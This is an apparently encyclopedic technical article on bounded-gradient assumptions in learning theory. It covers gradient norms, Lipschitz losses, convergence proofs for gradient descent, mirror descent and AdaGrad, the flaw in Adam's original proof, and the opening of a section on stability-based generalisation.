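# Bounded-gradient assumptions in learning theory and gradient clipping

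## Gradients, norms and what it means to bound them

A bounded-gradient assumption in learning theory states that the gradient of a model's loss, the vector from which a training algorithm computes its next step, never exceeds a fixed size G. Theorists use it to prove that training converges, that a trained model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that a training run reveals little about any one person's data. Many ordinary losses violate the assumption, so practitioners often impose a bound by gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient larger than a chosen threshold. The assumption's exact meaning depends on which gradient is measured, in which norm and at which parameter values, and papers differ on all three.

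### Training by gradient descent

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, which form a vector w with d entries. A loss function ℓ(w; x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters w predicts the label y from the features x. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) distinguishes the empirical risk, which is the mean loss over the n examples in a training set, from the expected risk, which is the mean loss over the unknown distribution the examples are drawn from. Practitioners train a model by lowering the empirical risk, F(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ), in the hope that the expected risk will fall too.

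The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of F. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇F(wₜ)

The number η is the step size, which practitioners usually call the learning rate. Each such step needs a pass over all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids the cost by drawing one example i at random and using only its per-example gradient gᵢ(w) = ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ):

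wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ gᵢ(wₜ)

If every example is equally likely to be drawn, the average of gᵢ(w) equals ∇F(w), so the noisy step is correct on average. In practice, practitioners usually average the gradient over a small batch of examples. Either way, the distance the parameters move in a step is the step size times the length of the gradient, so bounding that length limits how far a single example can move them.

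Proofs about these updates also depend on the shape of the loss. A function is convex when the line segment between any two points of its graph lies on or above the graph. For a differentiable function, this means every tangent plane lies on or below the graph: F(v) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, the sum of entrywise products. Strong convexity adds a term (μ/2)‖v − w‖₂² to the right-hand side, with μ > 0, so the graph curves upward at least as fast as a parabola. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that a function is strongly convex exactly when it is the sum of a convex function and (μ/2)‖w‖₂². Adding a squared penalty on the parameters, a common way to discourage overfitting, therefore makes any convex loss strongly convex.

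A loss is β-smooth if ‖∇F(v) − ∇F(w)‖₂ ≤ β‖v − w‖₂ for all v and w. If a twice-differentiable loss is both μ-strongly convex and β-smooth, its curvature in every direction lies between μ and β.

### Three sizes of a vector

The L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g, the L2 norm ‖g‖₂ is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm ‖g‖∞ is its largest absolute entry. In d dimensions they satisfy

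‖g‖∞ ≤ ‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d ‖g‖₂ ≤ d ‖g‖∞

The first two inequalities hold because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest entry, and because the squared L1 norm equals that sum plus nonnegative cross terms. The factor √d comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

A gradient with 10,000 entries, each equal to 0.01, has an L1 norm of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, an L2 norm of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. If the gradient instead has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, all three norms are 1. The two vectors have the same L2 norm, but the first is 100 times larger in L1 and 100 times smaller in L-infinity. This factor of 100 is √d, where d is the number of entries. Among vectors of this dimension with L2 norm 1, the first has the largest possible L1 norm and the smallest possible L-infinity norm, while the second has the smallest L1 norm and the largest L-infinity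 norm.

"The gradient is at most 1" means little without a specified norm. An L1 bound implies an L2 bound with the same constant, and an L2 bound implies an L-infinity bound with the same constant. The reverse implications also hold, but each multiplies the constant by √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 31,600.

Each norm on the gradient is paired with a norm that measures how far the parameters move. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines the dual norm ‖g‖⋆ as the largest value of ⟨g, u⟩ over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, so ⟨g, v⟩ ≤ ‖g‖⋆‖v‖ for every v. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other. Suppose each parameter in the example may move by up to 0.01, which limits the movement's L-infinity norm to 0.01. To first order, the loss can then change by up to 100 × 0.01 = 1 with the evenly spread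 gradient, but only by 0.01 with the single-entry gradient. These limits differ because the gradients' L1 norms are 100 and 1, even though their L2 norms are equal.

### Lipschitz losses

A loss F is Lipschitz with constant G if |F(v) − F(w)| ≤ G‖v − w‖ for all v and w in its domain. On a convex domain, a differentiable loss has this property exactly when ‖∇F(w)‖⋆ ≤ G everywhere.

Suppose the loss F is G-Lipschitz in the norm ‖·‖. A step of length ε from w in a direction u with ‖u‖ = 1 then raises the loss by at most Gε. Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives ⟨∇F(w), u⟩ ≤ G. This holds for every such u, so the dual norm of the gradient is at most G. Conversely, suppose the dual norm of the gradient never exceeds G. The loss then changes at a rate of at most G per unit of distance along the straight line from w to v, so the total change is at most G‖v − w‖.

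The straight walk requires a convex domain because the segment has to stay inside it. On a flat ring between radius 1 and radius 2, cut open along one radius, a loss equal to the angle travelled from the cut has a gradient of length at most 1. But two points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their losses differ by almost 2π, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

Some losses have no gradient at certain points. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), used to train classifiers with labels y of −1 or 1, has none where its flat part meets its sloped part. For convex functions, a subgradient can be used instead. A subgradient at a point is the slope of any plane that touches the graph there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Orabona proves the same equivalence for subgradients in any norm, inside the domain. Every subgradient of the hinge loss lies between 0 and −yx, so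 its norm is at most the norm of the feature vector x.

Restricting the parameters to a bounded region does not by itself bound the gradient. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives the example 1 − √x on the interval from 0 to 1, which is convex and takes values only between 0 and 1. Its slope at x = 0.0001 is −50, and its steepness grows without limit as x approaches 0. This can happen only near the boundary, because the slope of any convex function with values between 0 and 1 is at most 1/r in magnitude at distance r from the boundary. If a convex loss stays finite on a slightly larger open region, its slope is bounded on any closed and bounded domain inside that region, by the compactness argument that *Convergence Rates for Deterministic and Stochastic Subgradient Methods Without Lipschitz Continuity* (2017) mentions.

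### Why smoothness is something else

The Lipschitz condition limits the size of the gradient, and smoothness limits how fast the gradient changes. Neither implies the other. The function w²/2 is 1-smooth, but its gradient is w, which is unbounded. The function |w| is 1-Lipschitz, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so it is not smooth.

If F is β-smooth, its gradient norm on a region of finite diameter D is at most the norm at any one reference point in the region plus βD. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) say in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that this constant is usually very conservative. If F is β-smooth on the whole space and bounded below, a more useful bound holds everywhere: ‖∇F(w)‖₂² ≤ 2β(F(w) − inf F). The gradient can therefore be huge only where the loss is far above its infimum.

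### One loss that passes and one that fails

Logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems with labels −1 and 1, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). Its per-example gradient is

−y x / (1 + exp(y⟨w, x⟩))

which is the feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Whatever the parameters, its norm is at most that of x. If every feature vector has L2 norm at most R, then G = R works for every example and every w. The loss is also smooth, with β = R²/4. An example that the model gets badly wrong, say with y⟨w, x⟩ = −1,000, has a loss of about 1,000 but a gradient no longer than that of an example at −20, for practical purposes.

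The squared loss (⟨w, x⟩ − y)², by contrast, has an unbounded gradient, 2(⟨w, x⟩ − y)x. With x = 1 and y = 0, the gradient is 20 at w = 10 and 2,000 at w = 1,000. Bounding the features and labels does not prevent this, because the growth comes from w. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) lists the squared residual ‖y − Xw‖₂² among functions that are not Lipschitz. The unsquared norm ‖y − Xw‖₂ is Lipschitz, by the triangle inequality.

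*Lipschitz Modulus of Convex Functions via Function Values* (2024) shows that a convex function on the whole space is Lipschitz exactly when it grows at most linearly far from the origin. Logistic loss meets this condition, but squared loss does not because it grows quadratically. Without convexity, even a bounded function can have an unbounded gradient. For example, sin(w²) stays between −1 and 1, but its derivative 2w cos(w²) is unbounded. Neural-network losses are generally not convex, so a modest loss value is no evidence of a modest gradient.

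Even logistic regression loses its gradient bound on the whole space when the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂² is added, because the penalty contributes λw to every gradient. *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) uses this regularized form, which many people train in practice. The loss of the bound is an instance of a general conflict between bounded gradients and strong convexity.

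### Four versions of the assumption

The term "bounded gradients" refers to different assumptions in different papers. The table gives the common versions in the L2 norm. E stands for the average over the random choice of example. In the row for visited points, the average is also over the random path the run took to reach them.

| What the bound covers | Condition |
|---|---|
| Every per-example gradient | ‖gᵢ(w)‖₂ ≤ G for every i and every w |
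| The expected squared norm | E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² ≤ G² for every w |
| Visited points only | E‖gᵢ(wₜ)‖₂² ≤ G² for every step t |
| The noise only | E‖gᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖₂² ≤ σ² for every w |

Papers use similar names for different bounds, so readers have to check the formula to know which one is meant. Nguyen and colleagues call stochastic gradients uniformly bounded when their expected squared norm is at most a constant, written σ². *OptMuon* (2026), on an optimiser for matrix-shaped parameters, uses nearly the same name for a bound on every stochastic gradient at every point.

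A bound G on the norm of every per-example gradient is the strongest of these assumptions. By the triangle inequality, the same bound holds for any batch average and for the full gradient. A bound on the average does not limit the individual gradients, since two examples with gradients 1,000 and −1,000 average to zero. The per-example bound also implies the bound on the expected squared norm, with the same G, because an average of numbers that are at most G² is at most G².

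The converse fails because a bound on the expected squared norm still allows rare, very large gradients. If one of a million equally likely training examples has a gradient of norm 1,000 and the rest have gradient zero, the expected squared norm is 1,000² / 1,000,000 = 1. In general, with n equally likely examples, an expected squared norm of at most G² guarantees only that each individual gradient has norm at most √n·G. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) notes that a broader condition of this type does not exclude rare, very large gradients either. Such gradients may be harmless in an argument about average progress, but an argument about the influence of a single person's data must account for them.

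To compare the expected squared norm with the noise, split the gradient into its mean and the deviation from it:

E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² = ‖∇F(w)‖₂² + E‖gᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖₂²

Both terms on the right are non-negative, so a bound of G² on the left bounds both the noise, with σ = G, and the full gradient. Bounding the noise alone does not bound the full gradient. For example, gradient descent on w²/2 with exact gradients has no noise, but its gradients are unbounded. Khaled and Richtárik (2020) use this identity in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World* to rewrite bounded variance as E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖₂² + σ². To get a constant bound on the expected squared norm from this inequality, one must also assume that F is Lipschitz.

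Some authors make the stronger assumption that the noise stays below σ with certainty, not just on average. Koloskova and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise violates this assumption and that a single outlier in a dataset can make σ very large.

Squared loss violates even the averaged noise bound, the mildest of the conditions that must hold at every w. Take two examples with features 1 and 2 and labels 0. Their gradients are 2w and 8w, the mean is 5w, and the variance is 9w², which grows without limit. Upadhyay, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Variance*, and Vaidyan, Alacaoglu and Friedlander (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems*, both use least squares to raise this old objection. Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright (2025), in *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization*, trace a slightly weaker form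 of the bound on the expected squared norm to the 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro that founded the subject. They find looser alternatives in print by 1954.

A bound at visited points follows from the corresponding bound everywhere and is a much weaker assumption. It neither implies the noise bound, since it doesn't cover points the run never reaches, nor follows from it, since a noiseless run with too large a step size can still diverge. However, nobody knows beforehand where a run will go. Nguyen and colleagues give a small example with two equally likely losses, w²/2 and w, and a start at w = 0. A run that draws the second loss every time keeps moving left. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ten such draws in a row have probability 1/1,024 and take the run to about −2.9, well past the minimum at −1. Longer streaks can take it arbitrarily far, so no constant bounds the gradients on every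 possible run.

An average over runs is easier to bound, because the probability of a streak falls much faster than its length grows. Vaidyan and colleagues prove this for convex losses. They allow the expected squared gradient to grow with the squared distance from the starting point, and show that if the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the expected squared distance stays bounded. The expected squared gradient along the path is then bounded too, so they derive this bound from the algorithm instead of assuming it about the loss.

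## What the bound does in a convergence proof, and why the norm matters

The standard proof that gradient descent converges on a convex loss uses the bound G once, to replace the squared length of each gradient with G². The proof shows that after T steps, the average loss along the run exceeds the minimum by at most RG/√T, where R is the distance from the starting point to a minimiser.

### The proof, line by line

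Let w* be a minimiser of a convex loss F, let R = ‖w₁ − w*‖₂, and write gₜ for ∇F(wₜ). Gradient descent takes T steps of constant step size η. Expanding the squared distance to the minimiser after one step gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖₂² = ‖wₜ − w*‖₂² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖₂²

The middle term is the progress. Since F is convex, its tangent plane at wₜ lies on or below the graph at w*, so ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ is at least F(wₜ) − F(w*). The last term always works against the run. Substituting and rearranging gives

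F(wₜ) − F(w*) ≤ (‖wₜ − w*‖₂² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖₂²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖gₜ‖₂²

In the sum over all T steps, every distance cancels except the first and the last. The last one carries a minus sign, so dropping it keeps the inequality true:

Σₜ (F(wₜ) − F(w*)) ≤ R²/(2η) + (η/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖₂²

Nothing so far has required bounded gradients. Now replace each ‖gₜ‖₂² by G² and divide by T:

(1/T) Σₜ (F(wₜ) − F(w*)) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

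A larger step size shrinks the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at η = R/(G√T), where each term equals RG/(2√T) and the total is RG/√T. By convexity, the loss at the average of the visited points is no greater than their average loss, so the guarantee also holds at that average point.

With R = 10, G = 5 and T = 10,000, the step size is 0.02 and the guarantee is 10 × 5/100 = 0.5. Halving the guarantee takes four times as many steps.

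*Convex Optimization* (2014), a monograph on the complexity of optimisation algorithms, gives this proof for subgradients and for parameters confined to a convex set. After each step, the algorithm moves the parameters to the nearest point in the set. This projection never increases their distance to any point in the set, so the same argument still holds.

The proof also works for SGD, on average over the random draws. Given wₜ, the average of ⟨gᵢ(wₜ), wₜ − w*⟩ is ⟨∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w*⟩, and the last term requires only a bound on the expected squared norm at each visited point, E‖gᵢ(wₜ)‖₂² ≤ G².

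The term ηG²/2 reflects something that really happens. Take F(w) = 5|w|, a step size of 0.02 and a start at w = 0.05. The slope is 5, so the first step moves w by 0.1 to −0.05, and the second moves it back. The loss stays at 0.25 forever, which is exactly ηG²/2. Averaging the points rescues this particular run, because they average to zero. It does not help in general: *Convex Optimization* shows that no method which learns about the loss only by querying it point by point can improve on the RG/√T rate in high dimensions. (For smooth losses the gradient shrinks near the minimum, and a faster rate without G is available.)

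### Losses that change at every step

The derivation does not require the loss to be the same at each step. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied the case in which a new convex loss ℓₜ appears only after the algorithm has chosen wₜ. For example, a factory may have to decide what to make before it knows what the goods will be worth. The usual measure of success is the regret, the total loss minus that of the best fixed choice u in hindsight. Replacing F with ℓₜ and w* with u in the derivation shows that the regret is at most RG√T, or RG/√T per step.

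Orabona attributes the squared-norm terms to the algorithm having to choose wₜ before seeing ℓₜ. If it could see ℓₜ first, these terms would be zero or negative.

In the online setting, G cannot be removed. Suppose each loss is 5w or −5w, depending on a fair coin, and w must lie between −10 and 10. Whatever the algorithm does, its expected loss is zero. After 10,000 flips, heads and tails differ by about 80 on average, so the better endpoint would have a total loss of about −(10 × 5 × 80) = −4,000. The algorithm therefore does worse than that endpoint by about 0.4 per step on average, while the guarantee for a run started at zero is at most 0.5 per step.

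A constant step size of R/(G√T) requires knowing T in advance. Zinkevich's theorem, which Kim (2022) restates in *Research Paper Review*, instead uses step sizes that shrink as 1/√t. The distances then no longer cancel, and the sum keeps the terms

½ Σₜ (1/ηₜ₊₁ − 1/ηₜ) ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖₂²

The proof replaces each distance by the diameter D of the domain. This is valid only because the step sizes never increase, which makes every coefficient nonnegative. It also requires a bounded domain. Orabona notes that online gradient descent with changing step sizes can fail on an unbounded domain, so this requirement is not just an artefact of the proof. Both conditions are also relevant to the history of Adam's proof.

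### One very large gradient

Suppose that in the earlier example 9,999 of the 10,000 gradients have norm 5 and one has norm 500. The smallest valid G is then 500, so RG/√T rises from 0.5 to 50.

The line before the substitution gives a very different answer because it contains only the sum of squared norms, which is 9,999 × 25 + 250,000 = 499,975. Dividing that sum by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square norm of about 7.07. With the best step size for this sum, the guarantee is 10 × 7.07/100, or about 0.71, which is about 40 per cent higher than it would be without the hundredfold outlier.

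The choice of G also affects the run itself, because G sets the step size. Using G = 500 gives η = 0.0002 instead of 0.014. With that step size, the guarantee is about 25 even if the sum uses the actual gradients. Nearly all of it comes from the term R²/(2ηT), since 10,000 steps that small may not cover the starting distance. Keeping η = 0.02, tuned for G = 5, gives a guarantee of 0.75, although the run then takes one step of length 0.02 × 500 = 10, as long as the whole starting distance. The theorem allows for this because it concerns the average over the run, and one bad jump among 10,000 steps adds little to that average.

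The contrast is sharper under strong convexity. *Convex Optimization* proves that if F is also μ-strongly convex on the domain, step sizes of 2/(μ(t+1)) bring a weighted average of the points within 2G²/(μ(T+1)) of the minimum. For μ = 0.1 and G = 5, this bound is about 0.05 after 10,000 steps. Because the bound depends on G², raising G to 500 increases it to 500. But the proof again uses the sum of squared gradient norms, and putting the actual norms into that sum only doubles the bound, to 0.1. These step sizes do not depend on G, so here raising G to cover the outlier weakens the stated bound without changing how the algorithm is run.

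For ordinary convex losses, the desired guarantee is R√(Σₜ‖gₜ‖₂²)/T. Reaching it with a constant step size requires η = R/√(Σₜ‖gₜ‖₂²). Orabona points out that this is difficult because the sum includes future gradients, which depend on η. A lower bound rules out achieving exactly this guarantee without knowing those gradients in advance, though adaptive methods come close.

*Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2011) introduced AdaGrad, which sets its step sizes from the gradients so far. With a single parameter, the step size at time t is η/√Sₜ, where Sₜ = g₁² + … + gₜ². Suppose the iterates stay within distance D of u. Since Sₜ never falls, the step sizes never grow, and the distance terms add up to at most D²√S_T/(2η). The gradient terms, (η/2) Σₜ gₜ²/√Sₜ, add up to at most η√S_T. Setting η = D/√2 makes the regret at most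 √2·D·√S_T.

For a one-parameter version of the outlier example with D = 10, this comes to 1.0 per step. That is √2 times the ideal of 0.71, because AdaGrad doesn't know the gradients beforehand. AdaGrad needs D but not G, and the proof uses no bound on the gradients. However, one of the paper's two variants, which uses the average of all past gradients, needs a constant at least as large as the largest gradient entry.

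### Pairing the gradient norm with the domain

*Convex Optimization* calls it astonishing, in some sense, that the bound RG/√T does not contain the number of parameters d, but adds in a footnote that R and G may depend on d. The norm determines how much they do.

Hölder's inequality, the dual-norm inequality written out for particular norms, gives three ways to bound the inner product at the heart of the proof:

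⟨g, v⟩ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, ⟨g, v⟩ ≤ ‖g‖∞‖v‖₁, ⟨g, v⟩ ≤ ‖g‖₁‖v‖∞

Here v is the displacement from the optimum. The proof uses squared Euclidean distance, so it requires the L2 pair. For the other pairs, the proof needs a different way to measure distance.

Mirror descent provides one. *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (2010) credits the method to Nemirovski and Yudin. It starts from a convex function ψ and measures the distance from w to u by the Bregman divergence B(u, w), the height of ψ at u above its tangent plane at w. For ψ(w) = ½‖w‖₂² this is ½‖u − w‖₂². Each step chooses the wₜ₊₁ that minimises η⟨gₜ, w⟩ + B(w, wₜ), so it trades a lower linearised loss against staying close. The counterpart of the first line of the proof is

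η⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ ≤ B(u, wₜ) − B(u, wₜ₊₁) + η⟨gₜ, wₜ − wₜ₊₁⟩ − B(wₜ₊₁, wₜ)

The first two divergences telescope as before. Suppose ψ is strongly convex with constant 1 in some norm, so B(wₜ₊₁, wₜ) ≥ ½‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖². If the step has length b in that norm, the last two terms are at most η‖gₜ‖⋆b − b²/2, where ‖·‖⋆ is the dual norm. This never exceeds η²‖gₜ‖⋆²/2. Summing and choosing η gives a guarantee of G√(2B₁/T), where G bounds the dual norm of the gradients and B₁ is the divergence from the starting point to the optimum. In the Euclidean case, B₁ = R²/2 and the guarantee reduces to RG/√T.

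For stochastic gradients, it is again enough to bound an average. In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2021) state the L1 version with a bound only on the expected squared L-infinity norm. They also show that a mismatched norm is harmful in private training, where converting an L-infinity bound to L2 multiplies the noise by √d.

### A million weights that sum to one

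The probability simplex is the set of vectors with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. It arises, for instance, when a model mixes the predictions of d experts. Suppose every gradient entry is at most 1 in magnitude, and let d and T both be one million.

Gradient descent starts from equal weights, so R is at most about 1. A gradient with a million entries of size 1 has L2 norm √d = 1,000, so the guarantee is 1 × 1,000/1,000 = 1.0. This is close to worthless, because the loss at the starting point is already within 2 of the optimum. That follows from the L1/L-infinity pair, since no two points of the simplex are more than 2 apart in L1 and the gradient's entries have size 1.

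Exponentiated gradient is mirror descent with ψ(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) presents it alongside the Euclidean case. The divergence becomes the relative entropy Σᵢ uᵢ ln(uᵢ/wᵢ), and each step multiplies each weight by exp(−ηgᵢ), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This ψ is strongly convex in the L1 norm, so the gradient bound is in the L-infinity norm, where G = 1. The relative entropy from equal weights to any point of the simplex is at most ln d, or about 13.8. The guarantee is therefore √(2 × 13.8/1,000,000), or about 0.005. Gradient descent would need about 36,000 times as many steps for its own formula to give the same guarantee.

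For example, suppose the first gradient entry is always −1 and the others are 0, so all the weight should move to the first entry. The gradient-descent guarantee uses a step size of 1/(1,000 × 1,000), or one millionth. Each step adds about a millionth to the first weight, which reaches one half after about 500,000 steps. Exponentiated gradient uses a step size of about 0.005 and multiplies the ratio of the first weight to the others by a constant factor at each step, so the first weight reaches one half after about 2,600 steps. Gradient descent would also do well on this loss with a much larger step size, but the worst-case L2 bound doesn't justify one.

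Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, introduced exponentiated gradient and a variant that allows negative weights. They used squared loss, whose gradient is unbounded, so they bounded the features instead. With bounded features, the squared gradient norm is at most a constant times the loss, which the proof can absorb. If some weight vector u predicts perfectly, the total loss of gradient descent is at most ‖u‖₂²X₂², where X₂ is the largest L2 norm of a feature vector. The total loss of the new method is at most 2‖u‖₁²X∞² ln(2d), where X∞ is the largest L-infinity norm of a feature vector.

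Which bound is smaller depends on the problem. If three of a million features matter, each with weight 1, and every feature is 1 or −1, gradient descent's bound is 3 million and the other method's is about 260. If instead all the weights are 1 and each example contains a single nonzero feature, the bounds are d and 2d² ln(2d), so gradient descent's is much smaller. Kivinen and Warmuth's experiments on simple artificial data supported this. Gradient descent needed roughly as many examples as there were features, even when nearly all the features were irrelevant, while the number of examples the other method needed grew only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

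They thought the case with few relevant features was much more likely in practice, partly because people often add products of the original features as new ones. If the original features lie between −1 and 1, adding these products increases the feature vector's L2 norm but doesn't change its L-infinity norm.

### Boxes and sparse gradients

An L1 gradient bound fits a box-shaped domain, where each parameter has its own limits. If every parameter lies between −1 and 1, two points differ by at most 2 in L-infinity. The L2 distance between opposite corners is 2√d, or 2,000 for a million parameters.

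L1 bounds are also reasonable when gradients are sparse. In logistic regression on word indicators with a vocabulary of 10,000, the gradient for a review containing 100 different words has at most 100 nonzero entries, each at most 1 in magnitude. Its L1 norm is therefore at most 100, its L2 norm at most 10, and its L-infinity norm at most 1. Without sparsity, the L1 bound would be 10,000.

The L1 pair does not remove the dimension on a box, although the L-infinity pair nearly does on the simplex. Gradient descent started at the centre of the box has R = √d, and an L1 bound of G on the gradients implies the same L2 bound, so the guarantee is G√(d/T). *Private Convex Optimization in General Norms* (Gopi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists the best possible rates for stochastic problems by norm. The unavoidable factor grows from 1 towards √d as the norm that limits the domain goes from L2 towards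 L-infinity. The dimension matters, for instance, in a loss where each example concerns one parameter, chosen at random, and reveals whether it should be 1 or −1. Every gradient has L1 norm 1, but an algorithm learns nothing about a parameter until it comes up, and with far fewer than d examples most never do.

AdaGrad can do better when parameters come up unequally often. With many parameters, it gives each its own step size, based on that parameter's past gradients. Duchi and colleagues bound its regret by

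√2 · D∞ · Σᵢ √(Σₜ gₜ,ᵢ²)

where gₜ,ᵢ is entry i of gradient t and D∞ is the largest L-infinity distance from the iterates to the optimum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never worse on the box than their corresponding bound for gradient descent. If all parameters receive equally large gradients over the run, the two are equal, however sparse each gradient is.

AdaGrad's bound can be much smaller than gradient descent's when feature frequencies are skewed. Suppose feature i appears with probability 1/i², one case in a family that Duchi and colleagues analyse. For a million features, the sum in AdaGrad's bound is at most about 14√T, while the matching quantity for gradient descent is about 1,280√T, roughly 90 times larger.

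They also construct a sequence on which gradient descent does badly. A long run of examples contains only the first feature, until gradient descent's step size, which all features share, has shrunk to some small ε. The other features then appear one at a time. AdaGrad's step size for a new feature has not yet shrunk, so it learns the right sign from a single example. Gradient descent can move each new weight by only ε at a time, so its total loss is at least d/(2ε).

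### Adam's assumptions, and the trouble with its proof

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser that replaces AdaGrad's growing sum by a running average. For each parameter, Adam keeps an average m of recent gradients and an average v of recent squared gradients:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂, by default 0.9 and 0.999, are unrelated to the smoothness constant β. Adam then moves the parameter by −αm/√v, apart from a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant in the denominator. Multiplying all gradients by 100 leaves this step unchanged, so α roughly sets how far a parameter moves.

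The convergence theorem for Adam assumed bounds in two norms. Every gradient had to satisfy ‖∇ℓₜ(w)‖₂ ≤ G and ‖∇ℓₜ(w)‖∞ ≤ G∞ for all w in the whole space, and any two points of the run had to lie within D of each other in L2 and D∞ in L-infinity. The distance bounds are assumptions about Adam's own behaviour, not about the loss. The theorem also required convex losses, a step size shrinking as 1/√t, and a β₁ that decays towards zero. Its stated regret bound is of order √T and contains G∞ but not G.

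Even the experiment meant to match the theory did not fully meet these conditions. Kingma and Ba used the 1/√t schedule to train logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights, and the penalty makes the gradient unbounded over the whole space. They said that their analysis did not cover their neural networks.

The more serious problem was an error in the proof's treatment of the distance terms, which Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) identified in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. As in the online proof above, replacing each distance by its maximum is valid only if the effective step sizes α/√v never grow. AdaGrad meets this condition because its sum of squared gradients never decreases. Adam uses a moving average of squared gradients, which can fall as a large gradient fades from it, causing the step size to grow.

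The counterexample has a single parameter w between −1 and 1. The loss is 3w on every third step and −w on the other two, so the losses over three steps sum to w, which is smallest at w = −1. (Any number above 2 can replace the 3, with a matching β₂.) With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once v has settled into its cycle, the gradient of 3 moves w left by only about 1.05α, because √v has just jumped to 2.86. The two gradients of −1 move it right by 0.76α and 0.97α. Over the three steps, w therefore moves right by 0.68α, and it ends up near +1, the worst point in the domain. Plain gradient descent moves w left by 3α and right by 2α over the same steps, so w moves toward −1.

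Every gradient in this example is at most 3, and the domain is bounded, so the assumed kind of gradient bound did not prevent the failure. Reddi and colleagues extended the result to every constant β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the defaults, and to losses drawn at random from a fixed distribution. However, they choose the problem after fixing β₁ and β₂. For a given problem, a larger β₂ often helps, and the theorems do not imply that Adam fails on the tasks people use it for. Orabona concludes that tests on fixed datasets would not have exposed the flaw, because such data are not adversarial.

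Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so that changes in v can't increase the step size. Their theorem assumes bounds on the gradients and the diameter of the domain only in the L-infinity norm. Their proof also had a gap. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) gives a new proof for special parameter settings and a modified algorithm, AdamX, for the general case. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, advises readers to take the overall picture from Reddi and colleagues and the details from the 2019 correction. It also mentions another group that found errors in the original Adam proof and proposed a fix that leaves the algorithm unchanged.

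Newer analyses of Adam use different arguments. *How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (2025) bounds a discounted regret, in which older steps count for less, whenever β₁ ≤ √β₂. On a bounded domain with β₂ = β₁², the bound is again proportional to the square root of a sum of squared gradients, but this sum is also discounted. The result does not contradict the counterexample, because the regret it bounds is discounted.

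Other papers prove boundedness instead of assuming it. *On Convergence of Adam for Stochastic Optimization under Relaxed Assumptions* (2024) proves a high-probability bound on the gradients along the run, and *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) and *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis* (2026) prove that Adam's iterates stay bounded in the settings they treat. However, boundedness alone does not guarantee that Adam reaches the optimum. In the counterexample, Adam fails to reach it even though the iterates stay in [−1, 1].

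## Bounded gradients in generalisation guarantees

The bound RG/√T applies to whatever loss the algorithm minimises. If that loss is the empirical risk, it does not bound the model's error on new data. In a single pass over the training set, however, every example is new when SGD reaches it, so its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the expected risk. By the same proof, one pass over n examples therefore brings the expected risk within RG/√n of its minimum. This argument fails from the second pass on, because the model has already been trained on the examples. Later passes need an argument about how much the trained model depends on any single example, which also uses G, in two places.

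### Uniform stability

A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every pair of training sets S and S′ of n examples that differ in one example, and every test example z, the models trained on S and S′ have expected losses on z that differ by at most ε. The expectation is only over the algorithm's random choices, so the condition has to hold even for the worst pair of datasets.

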